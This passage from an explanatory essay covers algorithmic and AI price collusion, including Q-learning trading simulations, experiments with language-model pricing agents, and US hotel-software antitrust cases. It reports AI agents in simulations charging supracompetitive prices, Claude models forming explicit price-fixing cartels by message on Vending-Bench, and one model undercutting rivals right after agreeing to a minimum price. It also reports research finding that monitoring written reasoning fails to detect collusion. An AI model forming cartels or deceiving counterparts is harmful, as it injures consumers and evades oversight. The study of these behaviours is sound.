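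Financial traders usually can't see their rivals' orders, which makes retaliation harder. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether Q-learners could still reach collusive profits in a simulated market.

Each round has a new asset that expires when the round ends. Its true value v varies around an average of 1, and in the main experiments two informed traders know v before they trade. Noise traders place random orders. A market maker sees the combined orders and sets the price p. Another group of investors ignores news and buys less as the price rises. An informed trader who orders x units earns (v − p) × x. Large orders move the price towards v, which reduces the profit per unit for both informed traders.

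Let λ be the amount by which one extra unit of orders moves the price. If two informed traders each maximised their own profit in a single round, each would order (v − 1)/(3λ). In a perfect cartel, each would order (v − 1)/(4λ), a quarter less, so collusion here means trading less aggressively on good information. If λ stays the same, the cartel raises each trader's profit by only an eighth, compared with about half in the grinder market.

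Dou and colleagues gave each trader a Q-learner whose state contained the last price, the last true value and the current true value. They ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment, and each session continued until the strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds. Reaching that point took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. The traders earned collusive profits under a wide range of conditions, through two different mechanisms.

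The first route requires a price that reveals how aggressively the informed traders have been trading. This happens when there is little random trading and many investors ignore news. Early on, aggressive trading looks best to each learner because the other is acting at random. Once both trade aggressively, their profits fall, and so do the values in their tables. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that holding back is more profitable when the last price moved only moderately in response to the asset's true value. Holding back produces another moderate price, so the pattern lasts. After a large price movement, aggressive trading still has the highest value in the table, so both learners switch to it for a while.

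The learning traders studied by Dou and colleagues used what economists call a price-trigger strategy, retaliating when the last price suggested that another trader had traded too aggressively. When random orders had a standard deviation of 0.1, the collusion index averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10 per cent above the non-collusive level. When Dou and colleagues forced one trader to trade more aggressively for a round, both traded aggressively in the next round and earned less than usual. When they removed the last price from the traders' state, the index fell to zero. That result is stronger evidence of collusion than a price path alone, because it shows that the collusive profits depended on the information needed to retaliate.

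An unexpected random order can also set off the trigger. When the researchers added one equal to about 2.5 per cent of an informed trader's usual order, both learners traded aggressively for about two rounds. Larger random orders had a similar effect, while one of 0.25 per cent had none on average. Neither trader had cheated, but someone reading the records could easily mistake the episode for punishment of cheating.

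The second route appears when random trading mostly determines the price. If random orders push the price against an aggressive trader, it takes a large loss, and the value of that action in its table drops sharply. The learner then avoids the action, so the low estimate is never corrected. After a lucky gain, the learner repeats the action, and later results correct the inflated estimate. Aggressive orders are more exposed to random price movements, so the learners tend to drop them too early. Both end up trading cautiously, and each benefits from the other's mistaken caution.

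When random orders had a standard deviation of 100, a trader forced to deviate raised its own profit and reduced its rival's, but the rival did not respond. This route also appears when few investors ignore news, even if there is little random trading. The market maker then concentrates on pricing the asset accurately, so the informed traders must keep their orders small to avoid revealing what they know. As a result, random orders again have the most influence on the price.

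In the main experiments, each informed trader earned about 54 a round whether high profits came from price-trigger collusion or from the learning bias, so profits could not distinguish the two. Changing the conditions could, because more random trading weakens price-trigger collusion but strengthens the learning bias, and the traders' patience matters for price triggers but has little effect on the bias.

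Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that the researchers speak of collusion while denying any agreement, communication or intent. The objection is sound as a point about law. The price-trigger route is at most tacit collusion, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that even economists who follow the 2020 paper might not call the learning bias collusion. The bias looks more like a common cause, since both traders use the same learning rule and make the same kind of error.

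In simulations by Rama Cont and Wei Xiong, dealer algorithms that learned without sharing information still arrived at spreads above the competitive level. As with the missing odd eighths on Nasdaq, an observer cannot tell from a wide spread alone how it arose.

### What an observer could call an understanding

Two Q-learners that train together adapt to each other, and this is the closest thing to an understanding in these experiments. When Calvano and colleagues paired learners from different sessions, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with learning switched off, and an index based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They describe collusion in this market as a convention specific to the pair, since it does not transfer when either learner gets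 a new partner.

Such a convention can form without an agreement, but its fragility could help an investigator. If the two grinder shops had trained their Q-learners separately, the learners would probably have started well below 1.92 and taken time to adjust to each other. A price of 1.92 from the first day would suggest that somebody had trained them together or had given both shops the same finished program.

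| Process | Does the agent respond to a rival's deviation? | Is there anything an observer could call an understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward and punishment | Yes, with lower prices for several rounds | A convention specific to the pair, at most tacit collusion |
| Too little exploration | Perhaps, but the response need not make deviation unprofitable | No, only untested estimates |
| Spontaneous coupling | Only through changes in its own profits | No, although the prices move together |
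| No-regret learner facing a fixed lottery | The learner adapts over time; the lottery never responds | Not between the programs, though one owner may be counting on the other's algorithm |
| Price-trigger trading | Yes, but random orders can set off the same response | A shared pattern of restraint, at most tacit collusion |
| Learning bias in trading | No | No, both traders make the same error |

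## Language-model agents and what their written reasoning proves

A Q-learner's table may contain a low value for cutting the price to 1.66, but it contains no reason for that value. A language model in the same position can write that it will stay at 1.92 because a cut might start a price war. Anyone trying to prove a cartel between the two grinder shops would want that note, because it seems to show a state of mind, which a price log doesn't record. How much the note proves depends on whether its words affected the price and on what they would establish if accurate.

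### High prices from ordinary instructions

Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 compete in the same simulated market as the grinder shops. Like Lee's agents, the agents saw a table of recent results each round, here covering up to 100 rounds, and kept notes on their plans and insights. They also wrote out their reasoning before choosing a price. They could not read each other's notes, and nobody told them the demand formula or that the rival was a program.

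The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The "profit" wording added only that the agent should not undermine profitability. The "undercutting" wording encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers tested each version in 21 markets of 300 rounds.

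Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level with both wordings. Prices averaged 1.69 with the undercutting wording, and the collusion index was about 0.55. Prices were substantially higher with the profit wording, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. The reminder added no new information, since agents without it also answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more.

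A shop owner could easily choose the profit wording without thinking about her rival, so her choice is weak evidence of her intentions. She would also struggle to predict its effects. Fish and colleagues tried a third wording, which told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory this should weaken collusion, but prices again averaged 1.69, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as with the undercutting wording.

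In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording, and prices averaged 1.79. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 would have a collusion index of 0.89, but the average index was only about 0.43. Some of these markets must therefore have been much less profitable than the average price suggests.

### Sellers that differ from each other

Keppo and colleagues used a smaller open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They set each agent's patience by writing a discount factor into its instructions, and ran ten markets of up to 1,000 rounds in each condition. Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) charged an average price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price. Two agents told to ignore the future (δ = 0) settled at 1.47.

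Most differences between the agents lowered the price. A patient agent and an impatient one averaged 1.62. When only one of two patient agents could see its rival's past prices, the average was 1.58. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent without that information settled at 1.60 while the other undercut it at 1.55. The agent at 1.60 could detect its rival only through changes in its own sales, so at least part of its markup looks like independent behaviour.

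Pairing a patient language model with a Q-learner broke the coordination. The two never settled within 1,000 rounds. The lower of their final prices averaged only 2 per cent above the competitive level when the learner's table was frozen, and 8 per cent when it kept learning. Pairing the model with a 14-billion-parameter version barely changed the price, which averaged 1.78. The larger model held its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually followed it.

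Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers. They report prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But they measured all of these from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as sellers join the market. The correct benchmarks give higher markups:

| Sellers | Average price | Markup over 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Markup over that price |
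|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price for a market of that size. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but the table shows the lowest price in the final round, so even the cheapest seller usually charged well above the competitive level.

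Lee tested combinations of the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each of the eleven combinations ran in 20 markets of 200 rounds. Four Claude sellers had an average collusion index of 0.79, four Gemini sellers 0.72 and four DeepSeek sellers 0.24. Four GPT sellers scored −0.15 because their average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, drove away so many buyers.

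Mixing the models did not reliably lower the index. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together reached 0.92, the highest score, while markets with one seller of each model averaged 0.02.

The results depended heavily on where a model started and when it stopped adjusting. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. Both models lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then barely changed them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time and Claude sellers 18 per cent. DeepSeek sellers could therefore charge a few cents less than their rivals and keep the extra profit. Sellers following a reward-and-punishment strategy would have responded to that undercutting.

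### Whether the words affect the price

Fish and colleagues tested the effect of the notes by rewriting them. Their GPT-4 agents had written 88,419 sentences of plans, and 239 of them mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid. The researchers picked three of the clearest. They reset each market to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with one of these sentences, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

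Erasing the insights could have changed the price by itself, but when the researchers did the same with four sentences about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038. Since they erased the insights both times, the difference of nearly 0.08 between the two results must come mainly from the content of the sentences. A note can therefore influence the next price, at least in rounds 2 to 13, the rounds tested. The experiment does not establish that such notes keep prices high hundreds of rounds later, and fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned a price war.

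The agents also retaliated much less than their plans would suggest. With the profit wording, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next round. If the first seller kept its price down, the estimates imply that the other would eventually cut its price by only about 0.02. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners cut their price by about 0.24 after an undercut. GPT-4 might have responded more strongly to a larger cut, but these figures suggest that an agent that avoided price cuts for fear of a price war greatly overestimated how much its rival would retaliate.

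Some notes are wrong about the market. In four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. Each seller earned about 0.034 a round, less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.54 that round, and even a permanent price war at the competitive price would have left every seller better off. DeepSeek agents used the term "tacit collusion" both when they settled near the competitive price and when they settled well above it.

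Counting suspicious words in the models' notes does not identify the markets with high prices either. The prices and index scores below come from markets where all four sellers used the same model. The word counts cover every market the model took part in and give the share of its turns in which its notes contained the term.

| Model | Average price | Collusion index | "Price war" | "Collude" or "collusion" | "Cooperate" or "coordinate" |
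|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 4% | 21% | 46% |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 26% | 23% | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 53% | 34% | 24% |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek wrote about collusion most often and charged the lowest prices. GPT almost never mentioned it and charged the highest.

An explicit instruction not to collude can have a large effect that is hard to interpret. Keppo and colleagues found that two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged an average of 2.31, a price so high that it gives a collusion index of only about 0.14. When also told to avoid collusion, they averaged 1.04, barely above cost. If the instruction had simply ended an understanding between two otherwise competent sellers, their prices should have returned to about 1.47.

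### Accurate reasoning alongside high prices

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether agents' written reasoning matches their behaviour. (This is not the Lee who mixed the four models.) They ran nine models in two-seller markets and eight of them in three-seller markets, for 300 rounds each.

For the two-seller markets, a separate language model read each round's reasoning and listed its causal claims, such as a claim that the rival's price affects the agent's own profit. Lee and Park kept every claimed link that appeared in at least five rounds. They then looked for links in the agents' actual behaviour, mainly with the Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve a forecast of another that is based only on the other's own past. If adding shop B's earlier prices to shop A's improves a forecast of A's next price, the test records a link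 from B to A. An agent scored well if its stated links matched the links in its behaviour.

A second measure compared the agent's tone with its pricing. Lee and Park classified each round's reasoning as cooperative, competitive or neutral from its wording, and each price as cooperative if it was above the rival's last price, competitive if it was below and neutral if the two were about equal. The measure is the gap between the proportions of cooperative, competitive and neutral rounds in the reasoning and in the prices, and it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

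| Model | Index, two sellers | Index, three sellers | Match between stated and actual links | Gap between tone and pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Five other open models | −2.20 to −0.30 | −1.57 to −0.55 (four models) | 0.67 to 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

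The ranking in the two-seller column is more reliable than the scores themselves. One condition scored 1.04 on a scale that should stop at 1, and the benchmark profits do not fit the market that Lee and Park describe. If the agents earned their profits in the grinder market, ordinary competitive pricing would score about 0.30, so the scores for Haiku and Mistral would be very weak evidence that they priced above the competitive level. The three-seller benchmarks are close to correct, and with three sellers the two Claude models and GPT-5 still priced above the competitive level on average.

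GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, but it still charged high prices. Across the nine models, Lee and Park found no clear relationship between how well a model's reasoning matched its behaviour and its collusion index, although nine models are too few to rule one out. They conclude that monitoring written reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard. An authority that looked only for agents with inaccurate reasoning would miss GPT-5. Tacit collusion consists of watching a rival's price and keeping one's own steady, so an agent can describe it truthfully. A reader might still notice the high prices from the text, since the Claude models wrote cooperatively when they priced cooperatively.

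Claude Sonnet 4.5's low match may be partly due to the test. In one three-seller run, its agents discussed every rival in their reasoning, but the Granger test found only one of the six possible links between their prices. Sonnet's prices can settle near the monopoly level within 20 rounds, and the test can detect almost nothing once prices stop moving. A seller that held its price only to avoid retaliation could therefore describe its reasons accurately and still score badly. In the three-seller run that Lee and Park plot for GPT-5, prices collapsed and recovered midway, so the test had much more price movement to analyze.

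Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. Lee and Park cite work by Yanda Chen and colleagues from 2025, in which reasoning models that used hints inserted by researchers acknowledged doing so less than 20 per cent of the time. If shop A's agent never mentioned shop B in its notes, that would not prove that the agent set its price independently.

### What "avoid a price war" means

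One of the sentences that Fish and colleagues planted instructed the agent to protect its margins by not constantly undercutting its competitor, which risked a price war. The sentence contains an intention about the agent's own price and a prediction of how the rival would react, but it does not imply that the rival has accepted anything. A cartel member might write it, but so would any seller that had worked out for itself that price cuts provoke retaliation. If the words did influence the price, they are evidence against independent behaviour, but they hardly help distinguish tacit collusion from a tacit agreement.

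A model can write about avoiding a price war even while undercutting its rival. When Keppo and colleagues paired their larger and smaller models, the larger one eventually charged 1.75, just below the smaller one's 1.80. It wrote that this price would win a good share of the market while avoiding a price war, so the phrase here meant undercutting by too little to provoke one.

Notes about cooperation come closer to a common plan. One of Keppo's language models wrote that it was holding its price at 1.59 to foster cooperation and long-term profits for both sellers. That is an aim for the whole market, but theories of shared intention require both sides to know of an aim before they share it. The other seller was a Q-learner that could not read the note and whose prices kept changing erratically.

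A note that recorded assent would refer to something one seller had communicated to another, such as a proposal or an acceptance. If the agents had never exchanged a message, even that note would prove only that the model had invented a conversation.

If shop A's human pricing manager had written "avoid a price war" in a memo, the words would prove no more than they do in an agent's note. In the text-messaging case, Posner did not infer an agreement even from an email that called a price increase "colusive". But the manager might have had lunch with shop B's manager the day before, and the memo could be the only trace of what they said. If shop A kept a complete record of its agent's inputs and outputs, an investigator could check whether the agent ever had contact with shop B beyond the posted prices. Such a record could show that the agents never talked, although their owners still might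 have.

The investigator could also change the agent's note and rerun the agent, as Fish and colleagues did, which is impossible with a manager. But a manager's admission of collusion is more credible, because managers usually know that such an admission could harm them. A language model may write "cooperative equilibrium" because the phrase is common in texts about pricing, and Lee's Gemini sellers used it for an arrangement that was losing them money.

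Reassuring statements call for the same caution. In October 2024 Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers or form a cartel, and it answered that it would not. That may have been correct in the legal sense, since the GPT-4 agents in the experiments never made an agreement, but a merchant who relied on the answer could still have charged close to the monopoly price.

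### Agents that can send messages

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which models manage vending machines. In one version, several agents compete at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in this version in February 2026, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" *Claude Formed a Price Cartel* reports that the model had proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and that its three competitors agreed and raised their prices.

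Fish and colleagues point out that the agents in this simulation could communicate by means other than their prices, and did so to collude. The cartel was therefore an express agreement, with a proposal, terms and an acceptance. If real companies had owned the machines, a court would not have needed to infer an agreement from the prices. The messages also make the agents' use of the word "coordination" stronger evidence of an agreement. Lee's Gemini sellers wrote about cooperating or coordinating in more than half of their turns, although they never exchanged a message.

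In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models in a simulated auction had an optional chat channel. One seller wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Unlike a private note about price wars, this message names a price and a time, and it went to the rival whose agreement the sender wanted.

Private reasoning can add evidence even when agents exchange messages. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes a later Claude model that wondered whether its "collusion" was something it could "get reported for", then reasoned that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices by message. In a manager's memo, the question would suggest that the author knew the arrangement might be illegal. But the model believed it was in a simulation that allowed this coordination, so the passage is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real shop. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*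 reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

An express agreement may not show in the prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, when each bottle cost them $1.50. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). To anyone who saw only the prices, one seller undercutting the others by a cent would look like competition. Even if Sol never meant to keep its word, the other two had accepted the same minimum price.

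## Shared models, shared software and pooled data as surrounding circumstances

When two pricing agents exchange no messages, the evidence for an agreement has to come from the circumstances around them. An investigator would want to know who supplied each agent, what data it used and what the owners knew about each other's software. A shared supplier gives two rivals a possible way to coordinate, but it is also a common cause that could make their prices match without coordination.

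### Two appeals about one company's software

Two American appeals courts have ruled in cases about the same family of hotel-pricing software. One of the products, GuestRev, recommends room prices at least once a day. Rainmaker developed it, and Cendyn took it over in 2019. Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued Cendyn and several casino-hotels that used its software, and trial judges dismissed both cases on the complaints alone.

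Both groups of guests alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The hub is a central firm, here the software vendor, and the spokes are the competitors that deal with it. The rim is an agreement among the competitors. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts with one supplier. In the Texas cinema case, the manager who wrote to the eight film distributors was the hub, and the U.S. Supreme Court inferred the rim from what the distributors did next.

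The Ninth Circuit upheld the Las Vegas dismissal in August 2025 in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (FindLaw). The guests had abandoned their appeal on the hub-and-spoke claim, so the judges assumed that the hotels had not agreed with one another. The guests argued instead that the hotels' separate software licences, taken together, restrained competition. Each licence was an agreement between a hotel and Cendyn, and it left the hotel free to set its own prices. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

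The judges compared Cendyn to a market researcher. If several hotels learn from the same researcher that their guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, yet each still wants to win guests from the others. The trade handbook in the grinder example would have the same effect. The comparison fits price recommendations less well, because a researcher describes customers and leaves each hotel to decide how to respond to its rivals, while GuestRev's recommendations could take rivals' public prices into account.

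The Ninth Circuit also said that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential data, and that hotels free to reject a recommendation could still break the law by agreeing to follow it. In 1960 the same court upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association for circulating a price list. The list was not binding, but the dealers had agreed to use it as their starting point.

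The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the Las Vegas case on 20 April 2026. On 29 July the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi*, in which the guests had kept their hub-and-spoke claim and alleged that the software pooled confidential data. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the decision could lead to Supreme Court review. The two appeals courts disagree less than the outcomes imply, because the Ninth Circuit never ruled on a hub-and-spoke claim or on pooled data.

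### What the Atlantic City guests alleged

The hotels had asked for dismissal, so the Third Circuit had to assume the guests' allegations were true. Nobody has yet proved the allegations, and the court said it was drawing no conclusions about how Cendyn's software works.

According to the complaint, each hotel's computer system continuously sent its current prices and occupancy to the software, which analysed them with the same kind of data from competing hotels and recommended new rates several times a day. Each hotel allegedly knew this and knew that the others knew it, which comes close to the common knowledge in Lewis's account of conventions. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the software exchanged information. The appeals court replied that the guests could hardly be expected to explain a proprietary program before they had a chance to examine it.

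Pooled data matter because a hotel normally has good reason to hide how many of its rooms are empty, so if it reveals this to rivals, a court may ask what it expected in return. The Third Circuit cited its own earlier suggestion that interdependence may not explain why a firm would give its rivals confidential prices. It also noted that Kovacic and his co-authors classify exchanges of information among competitors as a super plus factor. But a hotel that sends data to a vendor may only want a better forecast, and may not care whether its rivals get one too. Better forecasts do not always help a cartel either. In a 2019 article that the court cited as a contrary view, Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker found that better forecasts increase the temptation to undercut rivals when buyers are likely to pay high prices.

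The guests also alleged that the hotels accepted 90 per cent of the software's recommendations. The hotels had the final say on prices, but the guests claimed Cendyn reserved overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them. The court thought such a high acceptance rate supported an inference of agreement, and added that competitors can fix prices without always sticking to them. The figure came from Cendyn's statements about its clients, and the Las Vegas guests had quoted the same figure from its marketing. An average across clients could conceal a hotel that often rejected the advice. A hotel might also accept nearly every recommendation because it trusted the software.

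A hotel's acceptance of pricing advice is more revealing when the advice seems bad for the hotel. Between 2017 and 2019, the Atlantic City hotels' occupancy allegedly fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. In 2022 they allegedly rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more. The guests argued that at least some of the hotels should have cut their rates to fill empty rooms.

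The guests alleged that Hard Rock, which opened in Atlantic City in 2018, belonged to the same conspiracy, but it did not follow the pattern. Its rates showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose. Its opening might help explain why the other hotels lost guests, but a new competitor would normally push their rates down.

### Empty rooms and gambling revenue

An empty room costs a casino-hotel more than an ordinary hotel, because the missing guest would probably have gambled. The Third Circuit cited state figures for 2019 that attribute about 55 per cent of the industry's revenue to casinos and 19 per cent to rooms. The judges reasoned that a hotel losing guests would therefore cut its rates unless it knew that its competitors would not undercut it. They wrote that this supported an inference of collusion and that "we can think of no other explanation".

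Interdependence is another explanation, and the grinder market can show how much the extra revenue weakens it. Suppose that each grinder sold also brings the shop 1.00 of profit on coffee beans. The competitive price of a grinder then falls to about 0.50, half of what it costs the shop, because both shops compete for the bean profits. Undercutting a rival at 1.92 also becomes far more tempting, since the best cut now raises a shop's profit for that round from 0.70 to 1.15. If the shops use the grim trigger, they can hold 1.92 at any discount factor above:

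(1.154 − 0.702) / (1.154 − 0.249) ≈ 0.50

Without the beans, the threshold was 0.39. A shop that reprices every day easily meets either threshold, so it could keep its price at 1.92 without an agreement, even though each lost customer costs it much more. Gambling revenue makes it harder to believe that the Atlantic City hotels ignored one another when they kept their rates up, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed to do so.

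The court repeated its earlier warning that motive and conduct against self-interest may reflect only interdependence, but it thought the casino allegations went further. It also relied on what Cendyn had told its customers. The company had allegedly conveyed to the hotels that they would all get higher prices if they all adopted the software. In a May 2020 trade publication, one of its executives advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". This was about two years after the alleged conspiracy began, so the advice is better evidence of Cendyn's outlook than of what first persuaded the hotels.

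Cendyn's alleged message to the hotels may be the most important allegation for the rim. If every hotel received it and could tell from it that the others were receiving it too, it would resemble the Texas letter. The guests will need to show which hotels received it, when, and how those hotels responded.

### Adoption over fourteen years

The Atlantic City hotels began using Rainmaker's products at different times between 2004 and 2018. The trial judge thought that decisions spread over fourteen years could hardly be parallel. The Third Circuit replied that the guests did not claim the conspiracy began when the hotels adopted the software. The relevant conduct was that all the hotels kept using it during the claim period, which began by June 2018, and that their rates and occupancy then moved together. The court added that such software adapts to new data, so collusion could begin later,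 when more competitors started to share their data.

A hotel could have bought the software for its own reasons in 2004 and joined a price-fixing scheme in 2018, so staggered purchases do not rule out a conspiracy. But on this theory the guests cannot point to a clear moment when each hotel committed to the scheme. The Texas distributors all changed their terms after receiving the same letter, whereas a hotel that keeps using software it bought years earlier may be doing so out of habit. The guests need evidence of what changed around 2018, such as a new feature or a discussion among the hotels.

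### The spreadsheet objection

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would violate antitrust law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The Third Circuit accepted the warning against condemning a whole industry for using the same software. It treated the hotels' case differently because their confidential data allegedly went into a common hub and came back as recommendations that automatically set room rates. Each hotel could also allegedly be confident that the others would not undercut it.

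The court then quoted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If "a guy named Bob" may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. The comparison fits the pooled data well but is less useful for establishing the rim, because Bob's clients have a common plan only if they use his advice on the understanding that the others will follow it too.

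The court noted that the guests will face a higher burden at the next stage. The text-messaging plaintiffs also survived a motion to dismiss but lost before trial.

### The RealPage settlement

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company, alleging that it used competing landlords' confidential data to align their rents. Under the settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software may not use competitors' non-public data to calculate recommended rents. The company may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

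These terms allow competing landlords to keep buying the same software but restrict how it may use their data. Landlords who use the redesigned product would be in much the same position as the Las Vegas hotels. Those hotels shared a vendor, but their guests didn't allege that the hotels shared confidential information. The settlement doesn't establish whether the landlords ever agreed with one another.

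Private lawsuits over RealPage's software continue before a federal judge in Tennessee. Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports that he refused to let state attorneys general join negotiations over a possible settlement, but said he would consider their objections to its terms.

### Taking the circumstances away one by one

In both hotel cases, people chose a common vendor and lawyers can ask them why, but the two grinder shops have no such vendor. To see what difference this makes, suppose first that they do have one, along with everything else the Atlantic City guests alleged. Both owners subscribe to one pricing service, which has told them that it works best if both use it. Each shop sends the service its daily sales and stock levels, and each owner knows that the other does too. A court could reasonably infer that the owners had accepted a common plan.

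Suppose there is no vendor and each shop runs its own agent, but the owners have set up a direct feed that gives each agent the other shop's sales and stock levels. This removes some of the evidence of an agreement, since nobody is recommending prices to both shops or inviting them to join a scheme. But the owners can no longer say that they shared the data with a vendor to get a forecast, and they have to explain why they sent it directly to their only rival. American law does not automatically forbid competitors from exchanging information, and an agreement to share stock levels is not an agreement to charge 1.92. A court could still treat the feed as evidence of a wider understanding, because it is conduct directed at the rival rather than at customers.

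Without the feed, the agents see only each other's posted prices. The owners still know that both shops use pricing agents and that both prices have settled at 1.92. The Ninth Circuit held that a Las Vegas hotel's choice to use Cendyn's software, knowing that its competitors used it, would not by itself establish an agreement among the hotels. The same reasoning would apply to the shop owners, so the buyers would need other evidence about what the owners did, such as a conversation between them or a decision to reward both agents for the shops' combined profit.

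In the final variation, neither owner knows that the other shop uses an agent, and neither has noticed that the prices match. Nobody at either shop could then have accepted an invitation or joined a plan, and nobody has information that a court could treat as a shared understanding. The only remaining evidence is the agents' design and behaviour, which may show whether each agent was responding to the other, but not that any person had agreed to anything.

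### One model behind two agents

The shops may still be using the same language model without either owner having noticed. Each might have rented it from the same developer, just as both might buy the same brand of till. The two copies could then set similar prices because they process the same facts in the same way.

An agreement or a shared model can make prices match, so the match alone is not enough to tell which is the cause. Comparing other sellers could separate the two. Suppose two grinder shops in distant towns use the same model but don't compete. If their prices also move together after adjusting for costs and public news, the model is a likely explanation, because the shops have no reason to react to each other or conspire. Lawyers in the Atlantic City case could make a similar comparison with Cendyn's clients in cities where competing hotels do not use its software. If those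 clients raised their rates just as much in similar conditions, the pooled data would look less important.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured how much a shared model makes agents bid alike. They created sixty agents by giving each of twenty language models, from nineteen developers, three different sets of instructions. The agents bid in simulated auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each agent bid in 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

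Agents will bid alike to some extent just because they see the same orders. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated how each agent's bids depended on the features of an order, such as its size and urgency, and subtracted the predicted bid from the actual one. They then calculated how closely these differences were correlated for each pair of agents. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two agents' differences rose and fell in exact proportion, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.

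At a temperature of 0.3, two agents built on the same model had a correlation of +0.110 when the researchers controlled for only two of the six features. The correlation fell to +0.059 when they controlled for all six, and to +0.053 when they also allowed the features to interact and tested the predictions on rounds not used to fit them. About half of the apparent similarity was therefore a common response to public information. For agents built on different models, the three correlations were +0.023, zero and +0.0001.

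The effect of sharing a model is real at that setting but very small. A correlation of 0.053 means that one agent's leftover bids account for less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the other's. The results also differed between developers, from +0.17 to −0.05. With the strictest controls, 0.3 was the only temperature at which the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero:

| Temperature | Same model | 95% interval | Different models |
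|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

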